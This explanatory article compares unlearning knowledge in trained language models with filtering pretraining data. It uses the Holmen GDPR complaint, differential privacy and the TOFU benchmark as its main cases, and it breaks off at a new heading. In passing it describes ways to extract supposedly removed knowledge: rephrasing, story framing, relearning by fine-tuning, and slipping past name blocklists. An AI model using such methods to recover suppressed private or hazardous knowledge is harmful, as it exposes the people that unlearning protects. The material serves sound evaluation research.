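# Removing knowledge from a language model after training, compared with never letting it learn

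## What it means for a model to lack a fact

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), usually billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The model picks up facts without anyone entering them individually, because they help with prediction. For example, it predicts the next word after "The capital of France is" better if its weights favour "Paris".

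Developers would rather their models did not learn some things, such as a private person's address, a fact that has since changed, or a technique for making a virus more dangerous. One broad remedy, post-hoc unlearning, changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge. The other is to act before or during pretraining, most simply by pretraining data filtering, which leaves the chosen text out of the training data. To compare the two, we first need to define what it means for a model to lack a fact, since a model contains no list of facts.

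### How a fact gets into the weights

Training relies on a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. One such step updates "millions or billions of parameters", according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. A sentence about someone's birthplace therefore has no address in memory. It nudges much of the network very slightly, mixed in with the nudges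 from whatever recipes and court rulings shared its batch.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data and intermediate states are public, and continued training them on ordinary text with added passages about invented entities, such as a fortieth government of Mars. In the main runs, each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart. The probability of the right answer jumped after each appearance, then fell part of the way back as training continued on other text. The model's knowledge at the end was the sum of these gains minus the forgetting in between. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains than paraphrase, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were about equal.

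If facts accumulate like this, models should recall common ones best. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports this, reporting that the probability of correct recall rises roughly with the logarithm of how often a fact appears in the pretraining text. A model's knowledge of a famous person's birthplace may come from thousands of documents, each of which contributes little.

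In the finished model, the fact is spread out as well. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave two models 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At chosen layers of the network, they then replaced the internal signal for the name with the signal for another person. If the answer was still "German", the model could do without those layers. The shortest chain that still gave the answer had about six stages on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B and about eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between them. For roughly four facts in five, a second, deeper set of layers could also produce the answer. It is unclear whether the models normally use this second set, but a developer who disables the first cannot assume that the second no longer works.

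Storage is localised in some respects. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that small sets of neurons can carry a recognisable step of a computation, such as getting from a city to its state. But the same neurons may also serve other computations. A model has to fit tens of thousands of tokens, and many more abstract meanings, into a few thousand dimensions. As The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes, many concepts share the same dimensions and overlap slightly. A change aimed at one fact is therefore liable to disturb others that overlap with it.

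The nudges can't be reversed by working out what the unwanted sentence contributed and subtracting it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) explains that each training update starts from weights that all the earlier updates have shaped. If the sentence came up at step 500, every step from 501 onwards went slightly differently because of it, and there is no efficient way to compute the total difference. Going back to a copy of the weights saved just before step 500 would remove the sentence's influence, but it would also lose everything the model learned afterwards. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper et al., 2024) contrasts the model with a database. A developer can find a record in the training data and delete it, but the trained model holds no matching record to delete.

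### The retraining standard

The forget set is the data whose knowledge should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should stay as good as before. The developer can train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone, and that model will have learned nothing from the forget set. Under the retraining standard, researchers judge an unlearned model by how closely it resembles this retrained one.

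The formal version has to allow for chance, because two training runs on the same data end with different weights. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. In the definition that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work, U succeeds if, for every set R of possible models,

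$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, nobody who looked at the resulting weights could tell with much confidence which of the two procedures had produced them. When ε and δ are both zero, the match is perfect and the result is exact unlearning. Work on language models often settles for less. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define success by the closeness of the two models' outputs and leave the weights out of it.

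A developer can unlearn a record exactly without retraining on all the data. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a scheme called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines their answers by vote. Within a shard the data arrive in slices, and the developer saves the weights before each new slice. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last save before that record. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple task with purchase data, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from models already trained on other images recovered most of the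 lost accuracy.

For large language models the scheme is close to unusable. Each model in the vote learns from only a fraction of the data, the saved copies take up a lot of storage, and the developer must set everything up before training begins. Bogen and colleagues point out that a finished model such as Llama 3 405B cannot be made compatible afterwards. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge SISA-style methods rarely practical for modern language models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers who do use these methods apply them mainly to the further training of an already pretrained model. This does not remove anything the model learned in pretraining.

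### A birthplace in ten documents

Suppose ten documents in a training corpus give Trieste as the birthplace of Ada Morvan, an invented painter, and the owner of one document withdraws it. That document is the forget set. A model retrained without it still trains on the other nine. Say the original model answers "Trieste" with probability 0.90 and the retrained model with probability 0.88 (the figures are made up). The retraining standard requires an unlearning method to remove only the 0.02 that the withdrawn document contributed. Leaving the model unchanged would nearly meet that standard. A method that reduced the probability to zero would fail it, even though it would satisfy someone who wanted the birthplace removed.

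Suppose the same document contained Morvan's telephone number, which appears nowhere else. The retrained model has no source for the number and will almost certainly get it wrong. Withdrawing the document, even when handled perfectly, therefore removes the model's knowledge of the number but not of the birthplace.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the field has conflated two problems. The first, which they call "untraining", is undoing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. The second is removing a piece of knowledge or a behaviour wherever it came from. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for the second problem, though most authors use it for both. The right comparison for the second problem is a model trained without any of the ten documents.

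That is much harder to arrange, because somebody has to find all ten documents. One may be an exhibition catalogue in Slovene, and another an interview in which Morvan names a town and only three paragraphs later calls it "the town where I was born". Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact may derive from records nobody has identified. A developer normally has a few examples and needs a method that generalises from them to the rest. Methods designed for untraining can do this very badly. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which such methods failed catastrophically when the forget set held only the corrupted examples that someone had found. SISA would not help much either, because ten documents scattered at random over 20 shards land in about eight of them, so about eight of the 20 models would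 need retraining to remove one painter's birthplace.

Even a model that never saw any of the ten might output "Trieste". If other texts mention that Morvan went to school there, "Trieste" is a sensible guess, and the model might give it a probability of 0.30. A model then lacks the fact if it gives "Trieste" a probability no higher than 0.30. Bogen and colleagues describe a real example, CommonCanvas, an image generator whose only training pictures of Mickey Mouse were personal photographs that happened to include him. It could still produce pictures resembling him without having trained on any of the copyrighted images. They conclude that retraining, which the literature often calls the "gold standard", does not guarantee what a model will output.

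### What the removal is for

How much any of this matters depends on the reason for removing the knowledge.

| Goal | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Privacy | The model reveals no more about a person than if it had never trained on that person's data, even to someone trying to extract it. |
| Copyright | The model stops reproducing the protected expression; the facts and ideas in the work may stay. |
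| Correction | The model gives the new fact instead of the old one, however the question is put, and draws the right conclusions from it. |
| Less hallucination (confident invention) | The model makes fewer false statements, because it admits that it does not know or looks the answer up. |
| Prevention of misuse | Someone who means harm gets no useful help, including help pieced together from texts outside the forget set. |

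Triantafillou and colleagues classify deleting a person's data at their request (a right under some privacy laws) and removing particular copyrighted passages as untraining. Removing hazardous knowledge belongs to the second problem, since it does not matter which document the model learned a dangerous technique from. Correction requires replacing the old fact with something else. Removing facts can make hallucination worse, because a model that has lost an answer may invent another.

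The goals also differ in whether suppression is enough. Suppression stops a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand real removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. But suppressing harmful knowledge seems inadequate for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change the weights, and anyone who can undo the suppression can get the knowledge back.

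### Three levels of testing

The simplest test is to ask ordinary questions about the subject and count the right answers. This takes little effort and covers most of what ordinary users will encounter, but failing the test is weak proof that a model lacks a fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model on the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model completed that sentence correctly for 99.5% of the facts tested, but got none right when asked in the style of a list entry, "- Capital of X:". A second model, which had seen other capitals in five different formats before going through the same training on the new ones, answered the list version correctly 97.7% of the time. The first model failed because of how the request was worded, and it still got none right after four times as much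 training on the capitals.

Persistent questioning is the second level. The tester still has only the prompt, but now tries to extract the fact by rephrasing, switching language, wrapping the request in a story, supplying half the answer, or trying hundreds of times. Many refusals fail under such questioning, and Xu and colleagues stress that a refusal alone does not establish removal. A model may also give a correct answer without having held the fact, by inferring it with the help of in-context information, meaning whatever the model receives in its prompt or through a search tool. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who types in a person's address and demographic details and gets back a correct inference about that person's health, drawn from patterns in data about similar people. To tell recall from inference, the tester has to put the same prompts to a model that never trained on the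 person's data.

At the third level, the tester has the weights and can measure the loss on texts about the subject (a higher loss suggests less knowledge), read and alter the signals inside the network, and train the model further. Jang and colleagues added one fixed direction to their failing model's internal state just before the answer, and accuracy on the list prompts rose from zero to 92.1%. A direction derived from birth years worked nearly as well as one derived from capitals, so the answers must already have been in the weights.

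Further training is a harsher test than persistent questioning. Removed knowledge sometimes returns after a modest amount of further training, whether or not anyone intended it to, which researchers call relearning. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of training needed to restore the knowledge when its weights are available. If people can reach a model only through a company's service, persistent questioning is most of what outsiders can try, unless the company also lets customers train the model on their own data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it with further training.

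## A false record about one person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian father who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When he typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT, it answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years for murdering them and trying to kill his third son. No such crime took place, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to a real one. These details come from a complaint that noyb (2025), a data-protection organisation in Vienna, filed for him with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025.

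It is unclear how the answer arose. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and noyb released only a screenshot of the accusation. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off and that the claim also came up in other accounts, but it has shared no evidence. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not reproduce the claim. Some of the true details may therefore have come from what Holmen had typed in the chat. Trondheim is also a reasonable guess given only that someone is Norwegian. The murder claim is harder to trace. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of anything, so the training data probably contained no document saying he had killed his children.

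The complaint rests on the accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model until it gave accurate results about Holmen, and to restrict the processing of his data in the meantime. It also suggested a fine. It named OpenAI's American company as the respondent so that Norway could handle the case itself, arguing that the Irish subsidiary makes no real decisions about the model. But noyb's online case log shows that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, the case was still pending.

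### What OpenAI could do

Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025).

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports that OpenAI told four Canadian regulators it cannot currently "reverse-train" a model to remove one person's information. OpenAI's reasons were much the same as those in the previous section.

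According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, when someone asks OpenAI for a correction, the company first checks that the information belongs to that person and that the model outputs it. If the information is wrong, OpenAI may try to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. If that fails, it puts the person's verified details, such as the name, on a blocklist, and filters catch those details in users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers. For a deletion request, OpenAI blocks the details in the same way and also filters them out of future training runs. Someone with a common name and no matching email address or telephone number may get neither remedy, because OpenAI acts only if it can tie the information to the person who asked. It gave the regulators no figures on how often it can do this.

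Ireland's Data Protection Commission has already closed one complaint about OpenAI's training data, described in its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). Someone in the Netherlands had asked for a copy of all their personal data in the training set. OpenAI replied that it has no index of the data by person. It searched for the complainant's verified email address, found nothing, and promised to keep their verified details out of future training. The complainant had objected to an earlier reply but did not respond when the regulator asked whether this one was enough, and the regulator treated the complaint as resolved. Holmen's case could end in a similar settlement, which would leave the legal question about the model unanswered.

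Web search has helped Holmen the most. ChatGPT now looks people up when a user asks who they are, and noyb accepts that it has stopped calling him a murderer. OpenAI also told the Canadian regulators that, after a correction request, it can nudge its models to search whenever someone asks about that person. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reproduces figures from tests with short biographies, in which GPT-5-Thinking's hallucination rate was 1.0% with browsing and 3.7% without. But those biographies were of notable people, and a search for a private person may return very little. Search also doesn't change the model's weights, so the old answer could come back whenever the model answers without searching.

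The federal commissioner accepted OpenAI's combination of measures as an adequate way to request correction and deletion. noyb rejects this kind of solution, arguing that a company is not allowed to hide false information from users while still processing it internally.

### What the law asks for, and whether it reaches the weights

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the accuracy principle, requires whoever controls personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17, the "right to be forgotten", lets them demand erasure on certain grounds, for instance when they withdraw the consent the processing relied on or when the processing was unlawful. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some kinds of research.

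European regulators have applied the accuracy principle to ChatGPT before. A task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that warning users about possible errors was not enough to comply with the principle (ITPro, *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*). Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for breaching the principle, in a decision published in December 2024 (analysed in Chiara, 2025). OpenAI said it would appeal.

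All of this assumes that an invented statement is personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The statement about Holmen seems to qualify, since it gave his full name and home town and read like a news summary.

The harder dispute is whether the weights are personal data. If they are, a person could in principle demand that OpenAI change them. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights hold only relations between fragments of words. On that view, people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model itself. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the European Data Protection Board instead treated a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if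 the likelihood is insignificant that anyone could extract the data of people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, using all the means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities have to judge this model by model, and if a developer trained a model unlawfully, the authorities may go as far as ordering its deletion. France's authority follows the Board and expects developers, before calling a model anonymous, to test whether personal data can be extracted from it.

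The Board's test fits memorised data well. It less clearly covers the false claim that Holmen committed murder, which was presumably never in the training data to be extracted. His complaint about the output can succeed whether or not the test applies, but he would have a weaker case for demanding a change to the weights.

The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that AI developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" when they process personal data. According to *AI* by noyb, which opposes such changes, a proposal in a leaked document from Ireland's 2026 presidency of the EU Council would put the interests of AI companies above people's fundamental rights. These proposals concern permission to use the data and would not settle what the weights contain.

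A German court has answered that second question, though in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no copies and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed only as probabilities spread over the weights. The judgment was open to appeal. A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, holding that its weights were not an infringing copy because they stored none of the pictures.

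Much of this disagreement is about the word "contain". In *VaultGemma*, a report on a Google model, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) deny that a model contains its training data in the sense of holding a copy, but they say that it memorises attributes of the data and can sometimes generate the data from them. The Munich court thought that was enough. But its reasoning depends on comparing the output with an original, and in Holmen's case there was none.

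### Deleting data and preventing an output

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model's training and suppressing an output are different aims, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. Holmen's case is a good test of this distinction.

Filtering a model's answers doesn't remove the underlying data, so it doesn't address a person's objection that a company trained on their data without consent. The filter may even require the company to keep the information, since OpenAI cannot block Holmen's name without storing it. Some authorities may still accept filtering. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove links from its search results in Europe but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. They expect regulators to judge output filters by whether the effort was reasonable, and in particular by how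 hard it remains to extract the information.

Removing data does not guarantee what the model will output, as the Mickey Mouse pictures in the previous section showed. Deciding what to remove is also hard. If a person asks an image company to delete pictures of them, the request might cover only portraits, or also family photographs, or even every street scene in which they walk past in the background. A narrow deletion leaves data from which the model can still learn about the person, while a broad one also deletes other people's data.

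If no document said that Holmen killed his sons, the forget set for that claim is empty. Retraining without an empty set means training on the same data again, so the original model already fully meets the retraining standard, even though it can still call him a murderer. We could instead put every document that mentions him into the forget set. The retrained model would then know less about him, but a user could still type his name, and the model might invent another claim. Even retraining the entire model would therefore not let Holmen be sure the output is gone, although noyb writes that he cannot be sure unless OpenAI does so.

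A block on his name comes closer to what he needs, but it also stops true statements about him and about anyone who shares his name. A user might get around it by describing him without naming him. The block exists only in OpenAI's own service, so it would not affect a copy of the model with open weights. The fine-tuning that noyb asked for would change the weights, but its purpose is still to change an output. For a private person, the right output is probably a statement that the model has no reliable information about them.

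### Removing personal details and duplicates

Preventive methods also can't remove a claim that was never in the data, but they can reduce how much a model learns about people.

The most direct method is to remove personal details from the training text. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that, before pretraining, it now filters public web pages and licensed data to detect and mask names, telephone numbers and other personal information. It did not build its current models on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so details that those older models had learned did not carry over in the weights. The federal privacy commissioner expects the filter to considerably limit the personal information used in training, but the commissioner's office notes that OpenAI still collects and keeps the unfiltered text. The regulators in Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI had no valid consent for the scraped data and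 could not obtain it, even if it masked personal information afterwards.

Masking also misses passages that identify somebody without naming them, such as one about the only dentist in a small town. A filter that caught every such passage would have to delete a lot of ordinary writing. Masking every name would also remove facts that people want a model to know, such as who wrote a novel. If the filter had removed every mention of Holmen, ChatGPT might not have known his home town, assuming that came from the weights at all, but it could still have answered his question with a crime story.

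Developers also remove duplicates. Web data contains many copies of the same page, and models are much more likely to recite text they have seen repeatedly. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence present ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often, on average, as one present only once. Deleting the extra copies therefore makes a model much less likely to recite a leaked address list that fifty sites have mirrored, but it helps much less when fifty people have each written down an address in their own words, because those texts are not duplicates.

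### Differential privacy

Filters depend on recognising what is private. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much a model can learn from any single record, whatever the record says. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset without one record. M is differentially private if, for every set R of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in R]+\delta$$

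and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

This formula is almost the same as the one for the retraining standard, but it compares a model trained on a record with one trained without it. If a model meets this definition, leaving it unchanged already counts as approximate unlearning of any one record. Bogen and colleagues mention that some people therefore consider deletion unnecessary for models trained this way.

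The usual method computes a separate adjustment to the weights for each record during training, rather than one for the whole batch, and shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size so that no record can change the weights much. It then sums the adjustments and adds enough random noise to hide whether any particular record was included. Very large batches help because the same noise is then smaller relative to the sum.

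Sinha and colleagues pretrained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, entirely in this way and released its weights in 2025. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most about one in nine billion.

Suppose, for example, that the telephone number of Ada Morvan, the invented painter from the previous section, appears in one training sequence, and that a model trained without that sequence would produce the number by luck one time in ten million. With ε at 2, the factor e² is about 7.4, so training on the sequence can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in ten million, plus the tiny δ. The limit holds for any prompt, and also for someone who has downloaded the weights.

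The team also tested directly for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy did so at a measurable rate.

VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, did worse on tests of knowledge than Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained normally. It scored 11.24 against 39.75 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 51.78 against 71.34 on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap. The Google team says privately trained models are about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

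Differential privacy has another drawback for someone in Holmen's position. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that models trained with it invent more. They trained GPT-J, an older open model, further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics too recent for its original training data. They then had it write articles from the titles and checked its claims against the originals. On the AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were right after ordinary training, compared with 33.8% after training with differential privacy at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before any of this training, the figure was 32.9%. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant, but human checkers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. VaultGemma likewise did worse on facts than the ordinary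 Gemma models.

Differential privacy would have limited what ChatGPT could learn from any single page about Holmen, but it would not have stopped the murder story. It might have made such stories more common. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise it adds during training flattened the model's predictions, so that wrong words gained probability at the expense of the right one.

### Facts repeated in many documents

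The guarantee covers one record at a time. If Morvan's number appears in k sequences, we have to apply the inequality once for each of them. With D″ as the dataset without any of the k, the limit becomes

$$\Pr[M(D)\in R]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D'')\in R]+k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

With seven sequences and ε at 2, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and the chance of producing the number may rise from one in ten million to about 12%. With ten sequences, the formula allows a probability above 100%, so it no longer limits the chance at all. These are worst cases, and the real chance may be far lower. But VaultGemma's training data does contain repetition. The mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. Sinha and colleagues state that the guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate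 records.

A developer would not want to close this gap completely, because a differentially private model can learn that Paris is the capital of France only if it could still learn this with any one page removed from its training data. Ramesh and colleagues found that such a model learns a fact only if it recurs several times, and that under stricter privacy settings the model failed to learn even facts repeated much more often. Differential privacy thus uses repetition as a rough sign that something is public knowledge. That is often correct, but the training procedure does not distinguish a rumour about a private person repeated on forty websites from a fact such as the name of a capital city.

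The same facts are also hard to remove after training. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on made-up biographies, some of which appeared more often than others, and then tried to make the models unlearn them. The more often a biography had appeared, the harder it was to remove. They saw a similar pattern with real facts in OLMo-7B. Damage to the rest of the model looked minor when they measured the probabilities it gave to set answers, but much worse when it wrote answers freely. A developer who checks only the probabilities may therefore underestimate this damage.

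This finding is awkward for Holmen because publicity has changed the data. When ChatGPT first called him a murderer, probably no document connected his name with a killing. Since March 2025, news sites have published reports that do, such as the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The reports all make clear that the story is false, but they repeatedly place his name next to the claim that he murdered his children. A model trained on them will have to learn the denial along with the accusation, unless OpenAI first filters his name out of the training data.

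## Two hundred invented authors

Nobody has a copy of ChatGPT's model trained without the pages that mention Holmen, so nobody can apply the retraining standard to his case. The best-known early attempt to make a language model forget something was also hard to judge, because there was no copy of that model trained without the material it was supposed to forget.

In 2022 Joel Jang and colleagues took text they wanted a model to forget and changed the model's weights to raise its loss on that text, the reverse of normal training. Many later methods build on this technique, called gradient ascent (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, *Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024). In 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, tried to make Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. They fine-tuned it on text generated by a language model, with plausible but wrong details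 in place of the real ones.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Position* how Eldan and Russinovich asked the model 300 questions about the books and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 0 to 5. The results looked promising, but other researchers soon got correct answers by offering multiple choices or slightly changing the wording. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that their tests might miss this. Even flawless unlearning would have been hard to recognise, because the web is full of text about Harry Potter and nobody knows how a Llama 2 never trained on that text would answer.

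### A test with a known right answer

*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), avoided the problem by using invented people. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all. In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s, often in August, and kept putting "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in their book titles. A model might guess details like these without having learned them. The team therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took title words from a list of real books.

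The researcher then fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs. Maini and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduces in the same order. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score from 0.364 to 0.985. The starting score is well above zero because a wrong answer that repeats the question's wording still matches part of the reference.

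Next, the model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%), using computation that grows only in proportion to the number forgotten. For comparison, the researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the remaining authors alone. Making this "retain model" takes little computation because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

Each author exists only in those 20 pairs, so undoing the documents' influence has the same effect as removing the knowledge, unlike in the case of Ada Morvan's birthplace. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. TOFU is a fairly easy case of unlearning because the developer knows exactly where every fact came from.

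### The truth ratio and forget quality

A model can refuse to answer, or answer wrongly, and still rate the true answer as the likeliest of several. TOFU checks for this with the truth ratio. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The researcher takes a paraphrase of the right answer, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and five wrong versions in the same form, such as one ending in "Romance". If q is the question, ã the paraphrase, â₁ to â₅ the wrong answers and |a| the number of tokens in an answer, then

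$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents turn each answer's probability into an average per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The right answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 per token and the wrong ones 0.2 on average, the ratio is 0.25. If it rates them equally likely, at 0.4 each, the ratio is 1.

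Even a model that has never heard of Montenegro will lean one way or the other on a given question, so its ratios will scatter. Forget quality compares the whole scatter with that of the retain model. Let F_u(r) be the share of forget-set questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most r, and F_r(r) the same share for the retain model. The largest gap between the two is

$$D=\sup_r\,|F_u(r)-F_r(r)|$$

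The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test converts D into a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. That p-value is the forget quality. A value close to 1 means the test found no difference between the models, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence that they differ. Maini and colleagues got about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a Llama-2-7B trained on all 200 authors with one trained without 20 of them.

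The score depends heavily on the number of questions. With two authors and 40 questions, the curves can be 30 percentage points (12 questions) apart without the p-value dropping below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of 10 points is enough to bring it below 0.05. A high score also reflects only one statistic on one list of questions. Xu and colleagues point out that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish exact unlearning.

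TOFU's other score, model utility, measures what else the model has lost. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, from three measures applied to each of three sets of questions, which cover the remaining invented authors, real authors, and the world in general. A single low number greatly reduces a harmonic mean, so eight values of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give a score of only 0.08.

### Why gradient ascent wrecks a model

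The network gives every possible next token a score z, and converts the scores into probabilities. For the right token y,

$$p=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},\qquad \frac{\partial\log p}{\partial z_y}=1-p$$

Ordinary training raises log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token. This pushes the token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, so the push is strong while the model is wrong and fades as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent pushes the score down with the same strength, so its push is strongest on answers the model has already lost. The push grows from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p has fallen to 0.01.

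It also never finishes, because it minimises log p, which has no lowest value. Reducing the probability p from one in a thousand to one in a million counts for as much as reducing it from certainty to one in a thousand. Each of these steps changes weights that the model needs for other things.

When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent on two TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then plunged, while the model began to produce gibberish. They call this "catastrophic collapse". Forget quality drops because the retain model still answers questions about unknown authors in fluent, wrong sentences, and a broken model does not. Stopping at the peak would help, but its timing varied between cases with no clear pattern.

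The obvious repair is to add a retain term, which trains the model normally on the retain set while it unlearns the forget set:

$$L=-L_{\text{forget}}+L_{\text{retain}}$$

For each forget example, the program draws one retain example at random. This slows the damage, but the retain loss cannot go below zero while the forget term can fall without limit, so the forget term can eventually outweigh it. Maini and colleagues tested this method along with plain gradient ascent and two variants. One keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones, and the other trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors.

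All four methods did badly. When the forget set held two authors, Llama-2-7B never reached a forget quality above 0.01, and longer training did not raise any method above 0.05. On larger forget sets, the models that scored well had become unusable. When asked about an author's plans, one produced the answer that she had a successful series "behind running running running". The damage was worst to knowledge most similar to what was being removed. Removing ten authors with the retain term lowered scores sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts.

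### Negative preference optimization

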